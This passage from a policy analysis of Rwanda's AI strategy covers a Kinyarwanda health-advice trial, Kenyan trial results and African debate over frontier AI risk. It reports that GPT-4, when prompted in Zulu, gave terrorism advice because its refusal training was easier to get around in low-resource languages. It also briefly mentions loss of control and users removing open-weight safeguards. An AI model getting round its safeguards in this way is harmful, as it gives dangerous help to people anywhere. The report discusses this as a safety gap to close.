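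Digital Umuganda still supplied the speech recognition and the app that collected the questions. The questions may be the most valuable local product, since developers anywhere can use them to test whether a new model gives safe advice in Rwanda. The team donated the full data set to the Rwanda Biomedical Centre. Researchers must apply through C4IR, and access depends on a "fair value exchange", meaning the people who supplied the information should benefit from its use. This gives Rwanda some real control over the data, though the benefit will depend on what C4IR asks for in return.

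### The field trial

The next step was what Rugege called a "silent" trial, in which the AI system produces advice for real cases that neither the health worker nor the patient sees, so its mistakes can't affect anyone's treatment. PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025) announced the trial's launch in July 2025 and quoted Rugege as saying that the partners were helping Rwanda to build "contextually appropriate" AI.

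*Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan to record 800 consultations in two northern districts. Software would turn each recording into an English transcript. GPT-4 would then produce a referral decision, five possible diagnoses and a suggested treatment. Panels of Rwandan doctors would judge whether the model's referral decision or the health worker's was better.

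The trial also needed patients' consent. Health workers would explain the study, use forms in Kinyarwanda and get written agreement before recording. Patients could refuse without losing care. This is better than a notice on a phone because a patient can ask questions, but she may find it hard to say no to the person she wants to treat her.

The recordings would stay on C4IR's server in Kigali, and the partners promised not to share the data with AI developers. Storing the recordings locally would give Rwanda control over them, but the country would still depend on an American model to interpret them.

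The protocol excluded emergencies, so even good results would provide little evidence about the cases where a wrong decision is most dangerous. The researchers expected to finish by December 2025 but do not appear to have published any results.

Trials elsewhere have been less encouraging than the Rwandan question-and-answer test. In Kenya, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) followed 9,691 patients at 16 clinics, where some clinicians had AI help and others did not. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, the result slightly favoured AI, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. They found no sign that the system was unsafe and concluded that any benefit was probably modest.

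In a separate evaluation, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) found that health workers followed good AI advice only slightly more often than bad advice. This is a serious problem for a tool meant for people with little training, who are the least able to spot its mistakes. The researchers concluded that such tools were "not yet a public health priority" in poorer countries. Rwanda's health workers have less training than Kenya's clinicians and might gain more from AI advice, but that is a reason to wait for the field results before expanding the project.

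### Access, skills and money

At the end of the interview, Signé asked Rugege for one piece of advice to policymakers. She told them to make technology accessible, affordable, usable and useful. She said people need electricity and internet connections, as well as devices and data they can afford. To make technology usable and useful, she wanted applications designed for the languages and circumstances of the people using them.

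The health project shows how much work each of these involves. By December 2024, about 1,500 community health workers, or roughly one in 40, had the government's smartphone app. The researchers had to supply phones to the people who recorded questions. Kinyarwanda answers also cost about a quarter more than English ones, because the models break Kinyarwanda into more pieces and companies charge by the piece. The difference is small for one question, but it applies to every answer in a language that AI companies have neglected. The Kenyan trial also suggests that even a cheap, fluent tool can fail to improve anyone's health.

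Skilled people are scarce too. In a New Times article republished by allAfrica in June 2026, Carl Mabuka described looking for someone in Kigali who could adapt a language model to sound natural in Kinyarwanda. He could think of only two people, and both were busy for the rest of the year. This is one employer's experience, but it suggests that the policy's emphasis on skills had not yet produced enough specialists. Rugege's plan to connect local developers with Africans working abroad could help sooner than new degree courses, if those working abroad have time for more than occasional mentoring.

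Training will not be enough if the people who complete it cannot find work. Young Rwandan developers told The New Times that they needed better infrastructure and more opportunities in the private sector, according to allAfrica. Without these, the best of them may leave to work for the foreign companies whose help Rugege hopes to attract.

Money for wider use is supposed to come through the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub. It began with $7.5 million from the Gates Foundation, and by June 2026 its backing was worth about $17 million. That is a lot for pilots but not for a national service. Rutunda and colleagues estimated the cost of having doctors check the AI's answers if every community health worker asked one question each working day. Even at a tenth of what the study paid its graders, the checks would cost more than $13 million a year, about three-quarters of the hub's total backing.

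Automated checking would be far cheaper, and *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* has already studied it using the Rwandan questions. Rwanda would still need doctors and engineers who could tell when the checker was wrong.

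## How do her priorities relate to the debate about frontier risk?

Rugege talks mostly about deployment questions, such as whether a borrower understands what she has agreed to or whether a health worker can question an AI system in Kinyarwanda. Much of the international work on AI safety concerns frontier risk instead. Her one formal link to that work is her seat on the panel that advises the International AI Safety Report.

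### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, the governments at the first AI Safety Summit, hosted by the UK at Bletchley Park, agreed to support a shared review of the science. Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it, according to the UK government's notice on the *International AI Safety Report*. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks, and makes no policy recommendations.

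Bengio's team sorts the dangers into three groups. Malicious use includes fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Malfunctions range from false medical advice to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks, such as job losses, come from the widespread use of AI.

The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* also had sections on bias, privacy, the environment and the gap between countries in AI research. For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier, where they thought the evidence was thinnest. They left broader social effects to other bodies, including the UN's new scientific panel. This division is reasonable, but it removed privacy, one of the subjects Rugege has discussed most, from the report she advises on.

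The 2026 edition still covers inequality at length. More than half of working-age people in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates use AI, compared with under 10% in many lower-income economies. Models perform worse in languages with little digital text. In one study, they correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture but only 12% about Ethiopian culture. They also recall facts about lower-income countries less reliably. Because most tests are in English, developers can easily miss these weaknesses.

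### What her seat involves

Rugege has been on the panel for the *International AI Safety Report* since the beginning. The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), lists her as Rwanda's member, as does the January 2025 edition. The UK government's list of panel members, updated on 4 July 2025, still included her. The 2026 edition lists the panel by country, including Rwanda, and its recommended citation includes "C. Rugege".

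The panel members comment on a draft, and the writers decide what to change. In 2026 the panel gave "technical feedback only". According to the UK list, members will also promote the findings in their own countries. Both editions carry a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual adviser or government. Her seat on the panel therefore does not show that she agrees with every finding, and there is no public record of what she said about the drafts.

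The panel's membership offers some support for her complaint about representation. Its country members came from the 30 nations invited to Bletchley, and only Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda are African. African states make up a tenth of the countries on the panel but more than a quarter of the UN's members.

Rugege has no recorded view on catastrophic misuse of AI or loss of control over it. Her interviewers mostly asked about Rwanda's institutions and economy, so we can infer little from her silence. She may have raised these dangers in comments on the drafts, or she may think they are exaggerated.

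### Which harms should come first?

Other African writers have taken clear positions on frontier risk. Liz Orembo, of the think tank Research ICT Africa, argues in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026) that the international agenda overlooks the harms Africans are most likely to face. Her examples include a credit-scoring system that shuts out informal workers and an automated welfare system with no right of appeal. She accepts that cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control are legitimate concerns, but objects that a model can pass every test for them and still hurt people once a weak institution starts using it.

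The usual remedies also assume that other institutions work. If a company publishes a report admitting that its model makes mistakes in some languages, the admission may lead to a fine or a lawsuit in a country with an active press, a well-funded regulator and functioning courts, but it may have no effect where those institutions are weak. Orembo also cites the UN scientific panel's preliminary report, which described systems that had translated antibiotics as insecticides.

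Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, has a similar order of priorities. According to Digital Watch, he told a roundtable in February 2026 that some scientists should study rogue AI, but that Africa's real existential threats were immediate ones to democracy, social harmony and human agency.

Rugege's recorded remarks are closest to this position. C4IR's health study supplies the kind of evidence Orembo wants, since tests in English alone would not have shown that one of the models failed in Kinyarwanda. But Orembo worries about people who have no way to challenge an automated decision, and Rugege's preference for light regulation does little for them.

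The opposing argument is that frontier risks deserve more attention in Africa because they may do more damage there. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, argue that AI-enabled attacks are likely to do the most harm where people are least prepared. They complain that many African governments treat safety and security as far less important than using AI for economic growth.

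A longer paper, *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024), sets out the reasoning. It examines how systems that match or exceed people at most cognitive work would affect existing weaknesses, such as fragile state institutions, recurring armed conflict and reliance on cheap labour. Cheap labour would lose its value to foreign companies, armed groups could fight more destructively, and repressive governments could hold on to power for longer. Abungu and colleagues also foresee mass manipulation and deeper cultural subordination. They warn that developers have no foolproof way to make the most advanced systems act on human values, and that failure could kill many people or even end humanity.

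This is mostly a forecast. The claim that Africa would suffer more is convincing for war and lost jobs, because the damage depends on local conditions. It isn't convincing for human extinction, which would be as bad for Norway as for any African country. The risk of extinction therefore gives every government the same reason to care about frontier AI.

Wiaterek and colleagues also give an example that is hard to place on either side of the argument. When prompted in Zulu, OpenAI's GPT-4, a 2023 model, gave advice on committing terrorism. Its developers had trained it to refuse such requests, but people could get around that training more easily in languages with little digital text. Poor coverage of African languages looks like a deployment problem because it mostly inconveniences the people who speak them, but here it also created a security hole that anyone in the world could use with a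 translation program.

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* takes on both kinds of risk. Wiaterek and Abungu are among its authors, as is a colleague of Orembo's at Research ICT Africa, so these positions are not rival camps. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* follows the three groups of risk in Bengio's report and covers everything from biased loan decisions to terrorists' use of open-source models. It has a five-part plan:

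- AI policy based on human rights, with priority for the people most vulnerable to harm
- an African AI safety institute
- public education about AI
- an early warning system for AI-driven threats, with tests in at least 25 African languages
- an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security

The paper's best-known figure is that only 11 of the 41 African countries assessed, or 26.8%, had any evidence of work on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The standard was low, since a country needed only a government framework, a government action or work by a group outside government. Only Kenya had all three. The data cover November 2021 to November 2023, and several countries have adopted AI policies since, so the figure is a poor guide to the current position.

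The paper also observes that the Kigali summit's declaration said little about AI safety. This is fair evidence of what the summit's organisers and signatories thought urgent, but dozens of governments had to accept the text, so we can't infer from it what Rugege thinks about frontier risk.

A single agenda avoids a false choice, but a ministry must still decide what to do first. A ministry with three AI specialists can't test a welfare system, write exams in 25 languages and prepare for cyberattacks in the same year. Orembo's order makes sense for harms that are already happening and that the ministry can fix by itself. Preparing for frontier risks makes more sense where one failure would do great harm and the preparation, such as backing up hospital records, is cheap and useful anyway.

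### Does low adoption protect a country?

Rugege argued in 2024 that strong AI rules were not yet appropriate in Rwanda, partly because few people there used AI. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* concludes nearly the opposite, that where adoption is low, the risks in Africa are no less urgent and may be more severe. Both positions can be right because they apply to different harms.

Her argument holds for harms that grow with local use. If 50 health workers consult an AI system that gives dangerous advice in one case in a thousand, a supervisor may catch the problem before many patients are harmed. If 60,000 consult it once a day, it will give dangerous advice about 60 times a day.

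Other harms don't depend on local use of AI. Suppose a criminal gang in another country uses an AI agent to find a flaw in the software behind a Rwandan mobile payment service, then exploits it to lock the company's records and demand a ransom. A market trader in Huye who has never used a chatbot can no longer take payments or pay her supplier. She is exposed because Rwanda uses digital payments, and she would be even if nobody in the country used AI.

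The gang's role is realistic. Bengio and colleagues report that an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and that criminals and state-linked groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations. Their evidence stops in December 2025, so it probably understates what attackers can do now. They were unsure whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. A country with little AI expertise will probably fare worse than average, because its defenders will be slower to use the same tools to find and fix flaws in their systems.

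There is less evidence about how often this happens in Africa. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* cites about 840 million cyber threats recorded in Kenya in the last three months of 2024, but that figure doesn't show how many of the threats did damage or how many involved AI.

Jobs can disappear in the same way. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI could give companies in rich countries less reason to send office work abroad. A call centre in Kigali could then lose its contracts because its clients adopted AI, even if nobody in Rwanda did.

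Rugege was talking about rules for AI within Rwanda. A stricter Rwandan law would not have stopped the gang, because it could not bind criminals abroad and would have little effect on the company that built their AI system. Better computer security, offline backups and a way to pay in cash would help the trader more. Low adoption is therefore still a reasonable argument against heavy rules for Rwandan users of AI. It would be a bad reason to delay preparing for attacks from elsewhere, but Rugege has not used it that way.

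### Why cross-border risk strengthens the case for a seat

The countries that host the leading developers can order them to test a model before release or to fix a dangerous one, but Rwanda can't. It could ban a product at home, but people elsewhere could still use it against Rwandans. If Rwanda wants developers to be more careful, it has to work through international bodies and other governments.

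This is a better argument for African influence than most of Rugege's because it does not depend on Africa's minerals, the size of its workforce or a trillion-dollar forecast. It also applies to the smallest countries, which have the least power over developers and need protection as much as anyone. Rugege does not appear to have made it herself, but it supports her conclusion.

African governments might also want different things than richer governments do. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are one example. Bengio and colleagues note that these models are especially useful to people with few resources, but that nobody can recall them after release and users can more easily remove their safeguards. A Rwandan startup may depend on the same model that a gang uses to attack a Rwandan bank. If only countries that can afford the alternatives write the rules, they might give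 too little weight to the startup's needs.

However, a seat is useful only at a body that can influence developers or share warnings. Rugege's panel comments on a report that recommends no policies. A seat among the government safety institutes that test advanced models would be more useful, since they may learn of a dangerous ability before the public does. Wiaterek and colleagues think African countries will miss important risk information unless they join the institutes' international network. Kenya is already a member, but it was the only African one in August 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), Thigo described it at a February 2026 event as the only member from the Global South. The institutes' power is also limited because, as Orembo points out, they test unreleased models under voluntary arrangements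 with the companies, which could withdraw.

### An African safety institute

People with different priorities mostly agree that Africa needs its own means of testing AI. Orembo proposes a regional institute under the African Union, because few of the continent's 54 countries could staff one alone. Wiaterek and colleagues would start with a working group under the Africa AI Council, then set up a permanent task force. This would be quicker than waiting for national institutes, provided the council becomes active. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* calls for a full institute that would test African models, study risks on the continent and obtain enough computing power to also evaluate frontier models.

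Rugege has no recorded view on these proposals, but they would change what her call for representation could achieve. Without its own test results, an African delegation can object to a safety standard but will struggle to show that a model fails in Amharic or a safeguard fails in Zulu.

The practical obstacles are large. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes how scarce computing power, missing test data and high prices together limit who can check a model. Testers working in African languages face the same kind of extra cost as C4IR's researchers did with Kinyarwanda, and because companies charge in US dollars, the bill rises whenever the local currency falls. Many languages also lack the material for a good test. In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime (2026) sorts African languages into four levels of readiness for safety testing, from "fully ready" to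 those that still need foundational support, based on available data, national AI policy, models' existing test scores and the number of speakers. The ranking is a practical way to decide where to begin, but it may leave speakers of small languages waiting longest.

Some of this work has started without a continental institute. In February 2026, research groups from Africa, Asia and Latin America launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. It plans multilingual tests, guidance for governments that buy AI systems, and evaluations of AI health tools. Balaraman Ravindran, who represents India on the same advisory panel as Rugege, warned at the launch that several such networks were starting at once and needed to coordinate. C4IR's Kinyarwanda questions would be an obvious contribution if the centre agreed to share them.

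An African institute would also need the companies to give it access to their models before release, and it could not force them to. In return, it could offer to help test the models in African languages. At the same launch, Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that extending careful, community-led testing to thousands of languages was a central difficulty for the industry. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, and Masakhane, a leading African research group on language technology, works on about 50.
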